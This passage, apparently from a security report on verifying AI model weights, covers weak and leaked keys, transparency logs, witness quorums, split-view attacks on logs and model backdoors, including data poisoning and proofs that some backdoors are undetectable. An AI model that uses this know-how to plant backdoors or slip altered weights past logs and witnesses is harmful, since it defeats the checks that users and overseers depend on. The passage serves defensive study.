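| By 2016 | Internet scans | 81 million | 313,000 |
| By 2019 | Internet scans | 75 million | almost 0.6% |
| By 2019 | Certificate logs | 100 million | 5 |
| 2021 log | Certificate log | 159 million | 8 |
| 2024 | Logs, servers and user accounts | 11.5 million | 0, apart from keys affected by a known bug of 2006–2008 |

Keys in the certificate logs are far less likely to be weak than those on the open internet. Lenski credits the logs with making certificate authorities more careful, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 2012 scan, which predates the logs, found only two breakable keys in certificates from authorities that browsers accepted. Most of the weak keys it found were in self-signed device certificates, which don't normally appear in the logs. Devices have improved too. Bitsight's *The Impact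 of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* sampled 10 million RSA keys from each year and found that the number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021.

The eight keys that Raddum and Våge broke all came from one authority, ZeroSSL, and were all for Vietnamese websites. Raddum and Våge then searched all 1.35 billion entries in the log for ZeroSSL's RSA certificates, found 716,000, and broke 355 keys. ZeroSSL blamed a single customer who had created keys in an automated browser.

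The first scan probably missed most of these keys because it had collected only one key from each pair. A random tenth of all keys includes both keys from only about one pair in a hundred, so such scans need nearly complete collections. These are hard to get. Raddum and Våge needed close to ten days to read the log, after their first attempt overloaded its server.

### A pattern inside one key

Some faults are visible in a single key, once someone knows what to look for. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes keys with regular blocks of zeros. The researchers traced one pattern to old versions of CompleteFTP, a file transfer program. Those versions built primes from 32-bit blocks but put only eight random bits in each, leaving the rest as zeros.

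The number 10,403 shows how this lets someone break a key. Splitting it into groups of two digits gives 1, 04, 03, so it equals y² + 4y + 3 where y is 100. That expression factors by school algebra into (y + 1)(y + 3), which gives the primes 101 and 103. With ordinary primes, multiplication carries digits from one group into the next, so this method fails.

Trail of Bits recovered 603 secret RSA keys made by CompleteFTP and 26 more with a second, unexplained pattern. The second pattern also appeared in the certificate logs, in expired certificates for companies including Yahoo and Verizon. Earlier scans for shared primes were not designed to find it. A clean result therefore means only that the keys passed the tests researchers knew to run.

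### Test keys and leaked keys

In July 2024 the security company Binarly announced a simpler failure, which it called PKfail. A computer with Secure Boot checks the signatures on the programs that start it up, and a master key controls which signatures it accepts. Manufacturers are supposed to create their own master key, but many kept a test key from their supplier's sample code. The supplier was usually American Megatrends International.

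Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reports a scan of tens of thousands of firmware images, which are copies of this start-up software. More than 10% contained a test key. The scan found 22 different test keys, and Binarly listed almost 900 affected devices. Someone had already posted the secret half of one key publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone with that secret half could sign malicious start-up code that the affected machines would accept.

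The signature checks worked as designed on each machine. Comparing firmware from rival manufacturers showed that they used the same key. Reading the certificate could also have revealed a problem, since most of the test keys were labeled "DO NOT TRUST".

*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images the public uploaded to Binarly's free scanner contained a test key, or 7.8%. (Pagani gives 8.5%, which is 791 divided by the number of safe images alone.) People chose what to upload, so this isn't a random sample, but the rate is close to Binarly's 8% for recent firmware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) found no affected device among 2025 releases as of May that year. Other leaked keys are harder to remove. Some manufacturers' keys for Boot Guard, an Intel security feature, became public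 in 2022 and 2023 but were still in use in 2025, because the processor hardware permanently stores a fingerprint of the key data.

Scanning can also show where a leaked key is in use. A secret key found in public code doesn't show who owns it, but anyone can calculate the matching public key and search for it in the certificate logs. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) did this for 945,560 leaked keys and found matches for 42,690. In September 2025, 2,622 of these keys still had a valid certificate, so anyone who had copied one could impersonate the website that used it. About a fifth of those from GitHub had been public for two years or more.

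Ferry and colleagues sent more than 4,300 emails to the owners and others who might help, and received 54 replies. They then asked the certificate authorities to revoke the certificates. By January 2026, most had expired and the authorities had revoked 484, but at least 84 were still valid. The project also depended on Google's archive of old logs. Downloading ten years of logs would have taken about two months, and operators often remove logs once their certificates expire.

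### A replacement key with no fault

Scans could find all these keys because someone had been careless. An attacker who wants to replace a publisher's public key can create the new one with ordinary, well-tested software. It will have no shared prime, blocks of zeros or warning label, and no calculation can distinguish it from a key the publisher made. A stolen key is even harder to detect because it is the publisher's own key. If the thief never posts it online, a search for leaked keys will not find it.

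A scanner that keeps a history of each publisher's keys would detect a replacement, but only the publisher could say whether it had made the new key.

### Malware with valid signatures

Collections of malware give some idea of how often attackers obtain working signatures. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,216,113 signed Windows files that were malicious or unwanted. About 1.3 million had invalid signatures that Windows would normally flag, often copied from other programs. But 1.9 million carried certificates from publicly accepted authorities. Most of these files were nuisances such as adware, but 228,206 were outright malware, signed under 11,797 certificates. The authorities had revoked fewer than 18% of those certificates, and 91,346 of the malware files still passed Windows' signature check when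 the researchers wrote.

The researchers attributed 284 certificates to a stolen key or a hijacked signing machine. The true number is probably higher, because they could not establish the cause for most certificates. Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen company identity and 39 days under an invented one. After the theft, 78% of the certificates were still used to sign harmless software, which suggests that the owners had not noticed.

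An older survey, *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017), supports this. It examined about a million signed malicious files and identified 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably stolen or misused. Eight of the publishers confirmed the abuse, and five of those eight had not known about it.

The five publishers could have found out sooner from a log. Kim and colleagues point out that no official list of code-signing certificates exists, and Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* argues that certificate authorities should publish them all in logs. That would expose a certificate issued to an impostor, but exposing a stolen key would also require logging each signed file, because the thief uses the owner's genuine certificate. Unmitigated Risk recommends that Microsoft log signed files too.

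It also describes an attack that needed no stolen key. ConnectWise, which makes remote-control software, stored some settings in a part of its program files that the signature did not cover. Attackers changed the server address there, so the program gave them control of the victim's computer. Every altered copy had a different hash but the same valid signature, which made lists of known malicious hashes useless. Model signatures in the OMS format avoid this gap because they cover the hash of each complete file.

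All these counts can miss a file made for one victim, because such a file may never reach an antivirus company. Zhao and colleagues, for example, included a file only if at least three antivirus programs had flagged it.

### Scanning model hubs

Model hubs carry ordinary malware too. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that the computer runs as it loads the model. A scanner can search for such instructions without running them, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that conventional antivirus software often misses malicious models. Attackers have also targeted services that convert models to safer formats, and have published models under names that imitate those of well-known companies.

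A scan for hidden code cannot show whether someone has swapped the weights, because in a safe format both genuine and altered weights are long lists of numbers. Searching those numbers for a backdoor is a separate and harder problem.

Comparing hashes is more useful for detecting substitution. Popular models are often available from several sites, known as mirrors, and software can collect the hash that each one lists for the same version. Suppose ten mirrors list the same hash and an eleventh lists a different one. The eleventh may have an altered file, or it may offer a different format or a newer release. The other ten may also be wrong, if they all copied their files after an attacker had replaced the original. A hash signed by the publisher is therefore much better evidence that a file is authentic than agreement among mirrors.

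The comparison also covers only what the sites list, and a dishonest site can list the correct hash while sending one customer a different file.

### Inferring a model's ancestry

Hashes can't link a quantized or fine-tuned model to its original, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. Lineage tools instead estimate whether one model descends from another. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares the two models' structures. If the structures are identical, it classes the models as related without reading the weights. Otherwise, it calculates five measures of similarity from the weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

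One of the five is cosine similarity. The tool multiplies each weight in one model by the corresponding weight in the other, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two sets' magnitudes. If a model has the weights 3, −1 and 2, and fine-tuning changes them to 3.1, −0.9 and 2, the cosine similarity is 0.999. An independently trained model might have the weights 1, 5 and 1, which gives 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. Real models have billions of weights, and between unrelated models the positive and negative products almost cancel out, so the similarity is close to 0.

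Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The reported rates imply these results:

| | Tool found a match | Tool found no match |
|---|---|---|
| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized version. Its errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four. The kit can also compare a model with a library of about 150 others. At a rate of one false match in 56, a model unrelated to any of them would produce two or three false matches. That rate is based on a single error, and Cisco included some deliberately difficult pairs, so it could be quite different in normal use.

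The larger problem for exposing substitution is that the kit counts a slightly altered model as related to the original. That is correct, but an attacker who adds a backdoor would normally start from the genuine model and change it slightly. The kit is better suited to catching a seller who passes off an entirely different model as a well-known one. Even then, the shortcut in the first stage is a weakness, because independently trained models can have the same structure.

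### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose a hub alters a fraction f of the copies it delivers. An auditor downloads copies at random and compares each with the genuine hash. One check misses the problem with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one altered copy is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f for small f, the auditor needs roughly 3/f checks.

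| Share of deliveries altered | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Random checks are therefore good at detecting widespread tampering but poor at detecting rare tampering. Hashing Llama 3.1 405B takes about 32 minutes, so three million checks would take one powerful machine about 185 years, not counting the downloads. The formula assumes a continuing stream of deliveries. If exactly one delivery in a fixed batch of a million is false, the auditor can avoid checking any delivery twice, but still has to check 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding the false one.

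Customers whose own software checks the publisher's signature don't depend on this kind of luck, however rare unsigned replacements are.

The formula also assumes that every delivery is equally likely to be checked. An attacker targeting one victim can send genuine files to everyone else, including any account that might belong to an auditor. If the auditor never examines a file delivered to that victim, the chance of catching the substitution is zero, no matter how many other files the auditor checks.

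## How can an attack on one chosen victim escape a public log?

Random checks will almost never find altered weights that an attacker sends to a single customer. A log can do better if the customer's software refuses unlogged files, because then even a file made for one person needs a public entry. To avoid that entry, an attacker can exploit software that skips the check or change what the victim's machine trusts. An attacker with the log's signing key can also falsely promise to log the file, or show the victim a different version of the log. An entry that goes unnoticed, like those for the false jabber.ru certificates, is a different problem because anyone could have found it in the log.

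### Software that skips the check

The easiest victim is one whose software never checks for a log entry, which is true of most software that loads AI models. The attacker then needs only a valid signature, or no signature if the software also accepts unsigned files. The attack leaves no trace in the log. The only evidence is the false file on the victim's disk, which someone can recognise only by comparing its hash with the publisher's.

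Browsers require SCTs, a log's signed promises to add a certificate, but no browser is known to check that the certificate was added. Treitz and Künnemann compared the major browsers by reading their documentation and running tests.

| | Chrome | Edge | Firefox | Safari | Brave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires SCTs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks inclusion itself | No | No information | No | No | No information |
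| Sends SCTs to an auditor | For some users | No information | No | No | No information |
| Log operators accepted | 7 | No information | 7 | 8 | 7 or 8 |

Even software that checks a log can do so incorrectly. The tools for the Go programming language look up each package's hash in a public log, and Go's developers fixed at least three flaws in this check in 2026. One flaw involved the proxy, a server that delivers packages and can also pass on the log's responses. Go's security team explains that the proxy could not alter a signed response but could send an empty one or one about a different package. The tools might then treat the download as verified.

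The developers fixed the other two flaws in August. OSV's *GO-2026-6179*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a malicious proxy could get an altered package past the check by forging up to two of the log's tiles, the files that hold its hashes. OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026) describes an attack in which the proxy and the log's server work together to deliver a package that the log does not contain.

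Nobody could have detected either August attack by reading the log. The trace would be on the victim's own computer, where Go's tools keep a list of the hashes they have accepted. Go's notice tells users to delete that list so that the repaired tools rebuild it and check every package again.

Sigstore, whose log some model publishers use, had a similar problem. OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026) records that Cosign, one of Sigstore's signing programs, accepted any valid log entry as proof under certain conditions.

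### Changing what the victim's machine trusts

The owner or administrator of a computer can add a certificate authority to the list its browser accepts. Companies do this to inspect their employees' encrypted traffic. A machine on the company's network answers in the website's place, using a certificate from the company's own authority, then reads the traffic and passes it on.

*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) explains that browsers do not require SCTs for certificates from an authority that someone has added by hand. Without this exception, inspection systems would stop working, and companies that run their own authority would have to publish the names of their internal servers.

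An attacker who can add a trusted certificate authority to one victim's device can impersonate any website with certificates that no log contains. The attacker needs only an employer's cooperation, malicious software or a few minutes with the unlocked device, and no log operator has to be dishonest. The added authority stays in the device's list of trusted authorities, where the victim or a technician can find it. The victim can also compare the certificate in the browser with the one that other people receive from the same site.

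An attacker who intercepts the victim's connection can replace model weights during the download, but this alone does not defeat a signature check, because the checking software has its own list of trusted keys. The attack works if the victim also fetches the publisher's key or certificate over that connection, as a first-time user of NVIDIA's catalogue would.

An intruder can tamper with the checking software's list too. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a change to the Sigsum project's tools for checking logged signatures. Users previously copied in a policy, which lists the accepted logs and witnesses and the number of countersignatures needed. They can now give a policy's name instead, which makes mistakes less likely. But if an administrator installs a policy file with the same name as a built-in policy, the tools use the installed one. An intruder with administrator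 rights could use this to substitute false witnesses without changing the command the victim types, though the file would remain on the disk, where someone could find it.

### A promise that the log's operators break

To deceive a browser without touching the victim's device, an attacker needs a false certificate and signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two log operators that never add the certificate to their logs. The browser accepts the SCTs, but monitors cannot find the certificate even if they download every log entry. Tiled logs are supposed to add an entry before issuing its SCT, but a dishonest operator can ignore that rule.

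The attacker can choose which two operators to corrupt. Treitz and Künnemann calculate that with seven accepted operators, users are safe only if at least six are honest, and with eight, at least seven. Each operator added to the list therefore gives the attacker another candidate. The browsers' lists also overlap almost completely. Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, confirms that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognises the logs on Chrome's list. Two dishonest operators could therefore endanger users of nearly every browser. Google, which runs logs itself, largely decides who is on the list.

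The victim's browser has received the evidence, because the false certificate contains the signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). Dahlberg and Pulls point out that an SCT with no matching log entry after the deadline proves misconduct that the operator cannot deny. Hicks cites earlier work showing that nobody can fabricate a case against an honest operator.

A failed lookup still needs investigation. An attacker on the network could replay an old answer from an honest log to make an entry seem missing, so the connection to the log has to be secure. An honest operator's log can also contain errors. IPng Networks retired one of its logs in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data in two entries of the tree.

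Chrome is the only browser in the table known to check for certificates that logs promised to include but didn't. In this process, called SCT auditing, users who opt in send Google a random selection of the SCTs and certificates they receive, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. If Chrome reports each certificate with probability p, and an attacker sends n false certificates to participating users, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with random downloads. For a single false certificate, the chance is p if the victim has opted in and zero otherwise.

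### What reporting reveals

Each report reveals to Google a site that the user visited, which is a good reason for Chrome to ask permission first. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a way for a browser to prove that a log has broken a promise without revealing which promise.

The method requires the log to keep its entries in strict time order. Suppose entry 501 is timed at 10:00:01, entry 502 at 10:00:04, and the browser holds an SCT from 10:00:03. The matching entry should be between 501 and 502, but those entries are consecutive, so it is missing. The browser sends Google commitments to these numbers, which fix them without revealing them, and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces Google that the hidden numbers fit this pattern and reveals nothing else. The neighbouring times must also stay hidden, because otherwise Google could visit a site it suspected and check whether that site's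 SCT fell into the gap.

The proof is about 330 kilobytes, and a browser needs about five seconds to produce it. The scheme is hard to adopt because log operators would have to sign several extra values for each certificate. Google would also learn only that a log had broken some promise. Browsers could then remove the log, but the website's owner would not see the false certificate, which is needed to trace the attack. Chrome's cruder reports are more useful for exposing an attack on one person.

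### A separate history

Sigstore and Sigsum signatures come with an inclusion proof, so a promise alone is not enough to deceive software that checks the proof. The attacker needs the log's operator, or someone who has stolen the log's key, to build a second tree that contains the false entry and show it only to the victim. This is the split view from the eight-entry example, where the victim saw root 70 and everyone else saw root 17.

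If the victim's software stores the last checkpoint it received, the operator has to keep extending the second tree for as long as the victim uses the log. The first genuine checkpoint to reach the victim would fail the consistency check. An attacker who controls the victim's network can block genuine checkpoints, and a victim who never connects from anywhere else may never discover the deception. Software that checks a model offline, using only the checkpoint in the signature file, is easier to deceive because it stores no earlier checkpoints, so the operator has to produce only one false checkpoint.

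The attack leaves a trace in the form of two conflicting checkpoints, but someone has to compare them to detect it. Researchers call the exchange of checkpoints gossip. It reveals little about users, because a checkpoint normally shows only the log's size and root hash.

Go users can already check their view of the log against an outside copy. Source Spotter, a service that follows Go's log, provides a one-line command on its *Checksum Database Auditor* page. The command uploads the latest checkpoint stored on the user's computer, and the service compares it with its own copy of the log. But a victim has to think of running the command, and an attacker who controls the network can block the upload.

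Browsers never adopted gossip. They have no standard way to contact one another, and home routers and firewalls can block direct connections between them. Proposals to pass checkpoints through websites were not adopted either.

### What auditing and gossip can prove

Treitz and Künnemann compared these defences using Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol or proves that there are none. In their model, attackers can generally intercept and alter messages but cannot break hashes or signatures. They asked whether, after a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone responsible and nobody else.

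| Design | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify the certificate's issuer | Can it expose a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the logs | No |
| With SCT auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| With SCT auditing and receipts | Neither | Yes |
| With gossip | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

Auditing works even if both logs have hidden the entry, because the browser sends the monitor the certificate itself, which carries the issuer's signature. With gossip, the monitor gets only a checkpoint. The monitor can use it to show that the log has two histories, but it can't recover the certificate from a root hash, and the operator can refuse to supply the missing entries. The monitor therefore can't tell whether the hidden certificate was false or who issued it.

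Gossip is still a strong deterrent despite this result, because every browser would probably drop an operator caught showing two histories, even if the certificate never came to light. The result for auditing covers only certificates that someone audits, and Chrome audits a random sample from volunteers. It also assumes that the monitor knows which certificates are genuine, which normally requires help from the websites' owners.

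Receipts can expose a monitor that finds a false certificate and keeps quiet. The monitor has to give the browser a receipt, which is a signed record of what it has examined. If the website's owner later finds the false certificate, the receipt shows that the monitor failed to act. Treitz and Künnemann devised receipts to test whether such a scheme was possible, and nobody has yet turned the idea into a detailed proposal.

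A customer who suspects a false model should keep the weights, their signature and the checkpoint from the signature file. The checkpoint could prove that the log's operator had cheated, but only the weights and their signature would show what the customer had received and whose key had signed it.

### How many witnesses must be dishonest?

Auditing and gossip can expose an attack only after the victim has accepted the file. Witnesses compare checkpoints beforehand and countersign a new one only if it extends the last one they saw. This protects the victim even on a network the attacker controls.

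Suppose the software has a list of n witnesses and requires countersignatures from k of them, and that f of the n are dishonest. For two conflicting histories to pass, each needs k countersignatures, or 2k in total. An honest witness will countersign only one of the two histories, while a dishonest witness can countersign both. The most that the log's operator can collect is therefore

(n − f) + 2f = n + f.

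The attack needs n + f to be at least 2k, which means

f ≥ 2k − n.

Suppose there are ten witnesses and each history needs seven countersignatures. Two histories need 14, so the operator needs 14 − 10 = 4 dishonest witnesses who countersign both. The operator shows one history to three of the six honest witnesses and the other history to the remaining three, so each history gets seven countersignatures. Three dishonest witnesses would bring the total to only 13, one too few.

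If the software requires only five of the ten witnesses, the operator needs no dishonest ones. It can show one history to five honest witnesses and a different history to the other five, and both histories will pass. The software must therefore require more than half of the witnesses.

| Countersignatures required, out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
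|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column shows the drawback of a strict rule. If all ten witnesses must countersign, one broken machine or one dishonest witness that refuses to sign can block every new checkpoint.

An attack with the minimum number of dishonest witnesses also leaves evidence. In the seven-of-ten case, three honest witnesses have seen the victim's false history and will reject the genuine one from then on. The attacker needs seven dishonest witnesses to hide the false history from every honest one.

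The formula holds only if monitors apply the same rule as users. If a monitor accepts checkpoints without countersignatures, the operator can show the history with the false entry to every witness and a clean history to the monitor, even if all the witnesses are honest.

Software also has to count logs and witnesses correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a Sigstore library. Developers could set the library to require proof from several logs, but it counted entries instead of separate logs, so one hacked log could meet the requirement alone. If software made the same mistake with countersignatures, one dishonest witness could be counted as seven.

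Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses don't judge what is in the log. They need only hashes, so an operator could get a tree countersigned and then withhold the false entry from monitors. A monitor would see a countersigned root that it could not reproduce, which would reveal that something was missing but not what it was. Möller, a Sigsum maintainer, describes a countersignature as evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to undo.

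### Witnesses in 2026

There are more witnesses than there are independent organisations behind them. Five groups of witnesses have published details.

| Who runs them | Witnesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TrustFabric, a team at Google | 15 ArmoredWitness devices | In operation |
| TrustFabric | 2 | Development and staging |
| IPng Networks | 2 | Testing and staging |
| Geomys, a company connected with Valsorda | 1 | Staging |
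| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | 3 | Production |

A staging witness is a final test before a production one, and its operator does not promise that it will always work. Geomys warns that its staging witness has a fair chance of hitting bugs. Transparency.dev says that TrustFabric is still preparing a production witness, and IPng Networks is building one, with no launch date.

Volunteers around the world look after the 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small purpose-built machines. But Transparency.dev counts them as one unit for reputation, because TrustFabric is behind them all. Rudberg acknowledges a similar weakness in the last group, whose three companies have the same parent. The table's 23 witnesses therefore have only four independent owners, and only one of the four offers witnesses labelled as production.

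Some rules that sound safe are also weak. Rudberg gives three out of five witnesses as an example of a simple policy, and one of Sigsum's test policies requires two out of three. In both cases, 2k − n is 1, so a dishonest log operator needs the help of only one witness. A policy published for GNU inetutils, a collection of network programs, requires three of five ArmoredWitness devices, all part of TrustFabric's network.

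Sigsum requires countersignatures from witnesses, but other logs have had witnesses without requiring their countersignatures. TrustFabric's earlier witness network followed the logs of Go, Sigstore and Android, among others, but a witness protects users only if their software rejects checkpoints that lack its countersignature. Browsers accept signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), which don't carry witness countersignatures.

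Sigstore, whose log IBM uses, is the important case for AI models. When Sigstore launched the new version of its log, it said witnessing would follow soon. It has since decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future, partly because the move to quantum-resistant signatures will force users to update their software anyway. Someone who verifies a model in the usual way today therefore still has to trust the log's operator.

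Witnesses need quantum-resistant keys as well, and IPng Networks already publishes one for each of its two witnesses, next to the Ed25519 key.

### Orders to the publisher and the log

A government that wants altered weights on one customer's machines could serve secret orders on both the model's publisher and the log's operator. The publisher signs the altered file, and the operator signs a private tree that contains an entry for that file. If the customer's software does not require witnesses, it accepts both, and monitors see nothing unusual. The only evidence is on the customer's disk. An investigator who found it could ask the operator for a consistency proof between the customer's checkpoint and a public one, which the operator could not supply.

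If the software requires seven of ten witnesses, the government also needs at least four of them. If the list had no more than three witnesses in any one country, a single government could not legally compel four, but it could still seek help from another government or hack the fourth witness.

Common ownership can undo this protection. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, which share a parent company, run both logs and two of the three witnesses in Sigsum's first production policy, so one order to the parent might reach everything the policy relies on. Spreading the ArmoredWitness devices among volunteers makes the operators harder to coerce, but the devices all run software from one team, TrustFabric. The team records each version in its own log, so an update made under a court order should at least leave an entry there.

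A government could also order the publisher to sign a substitute, which would then be logged as usual. The entry would be public, and the publisher would know why it was there, but the order may forbid the publisher to say so. Publishers usually detect the use of a stolen signing key by comparing the log with their own records, but that comparison does not help users if the publisher must keep the result secret.

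Outsiders could make the comparison instead if the publisher committed in advance to releasing every file it signs. Anyone could then question a log entry that matched no released file. A publisher that also signs private versions for individual customers could not make this commitment. Its log would already contain entries that matched no released file, so one more would attract no attention.

A government could also get around the witnesses by compelling the supplier of the customer's checking software to send that one customer an update that no longer requires countersignatures. The update would be exposed only if the software already on the machine required a countersigned log entry for its own replacement.

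## What if the weights were altered before they were signed?

An attacker who alters the weights before the publisher signs them can let the public log work normally, whereas one who targets a single victim has to keep a false file out of the log or hide its entry. Suppose an engineer at the start-up adds a backdoor to its translation model during training. The start-up then hashes, signs and logs the altered weights as usual, and witnesses countersign the checkpoint. When the start-up compares the log with its own list of releases, the two match. Every customer's check also succeeds, even though the model they load contains the backdoor.

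Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm that a model is the one its publisher released before they test how it behaves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. That check helps against a hacked download site, but it can't reveal a change made before signing, because the altered file is the one the publisher released. To find the change, someone has to examine the weights or check how the publisher made them.

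### SolarWinds and ByteDance

The best-known software attack of this kind was on SolarWinds, whose Orion program helps companies manage their networks. Intruders put a tool called Sunspot on the company's build system, which turns programmers' source code into the program customers run. SecurityWeek reports that Sunspot checked every second for signs of a build. When it detected one for Orion, it replaced a single source file with a version containing a backdoor. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, describes safeguards that kept the swap from making the build fail, since a failure might have alerted the developers.

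SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders put test code in an update in October 2019 and used Sunspot to insert the real backdoor in February 2020. A log would have accurately recorded both the test update and the backdoored one.

The known case in AI training is less stealthy. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with a model's training that summer, TechNode reports. The company had dismissed the intern in August. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, alleging code tampering, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case* (2024) describes the allegation as one of a deliberate attack on ByteDance's training systems.

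The extent of the damage is unclear. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million in its headline, about nine times what ByteDance asked for in court. ByteDance said that online claims of millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated and that its online services were unaffected. None of these reports suggests that the intern hid a behaviour in a released model. But if ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee was able to change a training run, and a signature added at the end would not have revealed the change.

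### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

Reproducible builds give software developers a good defence against tools like Sunspot. In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces the same program, down to the last bit, so independent parties can build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. Suppose the publisher's version has a hash beginning 7c41, while three outside builders all get 93ae. Either the outsiders used different source code or settings, or someone has altered the publisher's version. To avoid discovery, an attacker would have to make the same change on all four machines.

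If Orion's build had been reproducible, a second build on a machine that the intruders had not reached would have produced a different hash. Orion's source code is not public, so SolarWinds would have had to run the second build itself or give trusted outsiders access to the code. A log can record each builder's signed hash, and users' software can refuse a program unless several builders' hashes match. Comparing hashes would not expose a backdoor in the source code or in a build tool that every builder uses, but programmers can at least read source code.

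The equivalent check for a model would be to repeat the training and compare the weights. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders have no practical way to do this for a large language model, even if its makers publish everything.

One obstacle is that a full repeat takes as much computing as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing as all the developers combined.

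Outsiders also rarely have the training data. For most widely used models, developers publish only the weights or nothing. A few models, such as OLMo and Apertus, have public data and code too. Zingg and colleagues note that publishing data exposes a company to lawsuits over copyright and personal information. Some publishers release only a list of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change.

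Even with the data and the money, two honest training runs will almost certainly give different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A large training run uses many processors at once, so the order of the additions can vary. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences build up. The final hashes will differ whether or not anyone has tampered with the weights.

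Researchers have developed ways to make training exactly repeatable so that it can be checked. Zingg and colleagues report that one of these works for models with about a billion parameters (weights), but it is still too inefficient for the largest models. An exact repeat would also reproduce any backdoor that came from the training data, and nobody can read all of that data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

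### Proofs about hidden backdoors

If nobody can repeat the training, an inspector can still study the finished weights, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this cannot always reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

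They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They proved two separate results:

- **The inspector can only query the model.** Any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can have a backdoor that such an inspector cannot detect. The inspector cannot find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that a secure digital signature scheme exists.
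- **The inspector has the weights and the training data.** The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer. It assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training and that certain mathematical problems are hard. For the first kind of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it is a search for a faint pattern in noisy data. Anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve the problem.

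The first result does not depend on any particular signature scheme, so it would still hold if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, as long as another scheme remained secure. The second does not cover language models, so it leaves open whether an inspector with a language model's weights could always find a backdoor. If its assumptions hold, though, no scanner can work for every kind of model.

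Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an inspector with enough labelled examples can learn the secret rule that sets off a backdoor, provided the rule reached the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model learned the rule from 1,000 examples, an inspector with 1,000 examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training procedure.

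The inspector therefore needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which are hard to get before anyone has noticed an attack. The proof also does not cover attackers who change the weights directly, so it is more useful against an outsider who tampers with training data than against an employee with access to the weights.

### What scanners have found

Scanners are good at detecting simple backdoors in small models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied adapters, the small add-on files that adjust a model. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and trained a detector on known good and bad examples. The detector correctly classified every test adapter for three models with two or three billion parameters.

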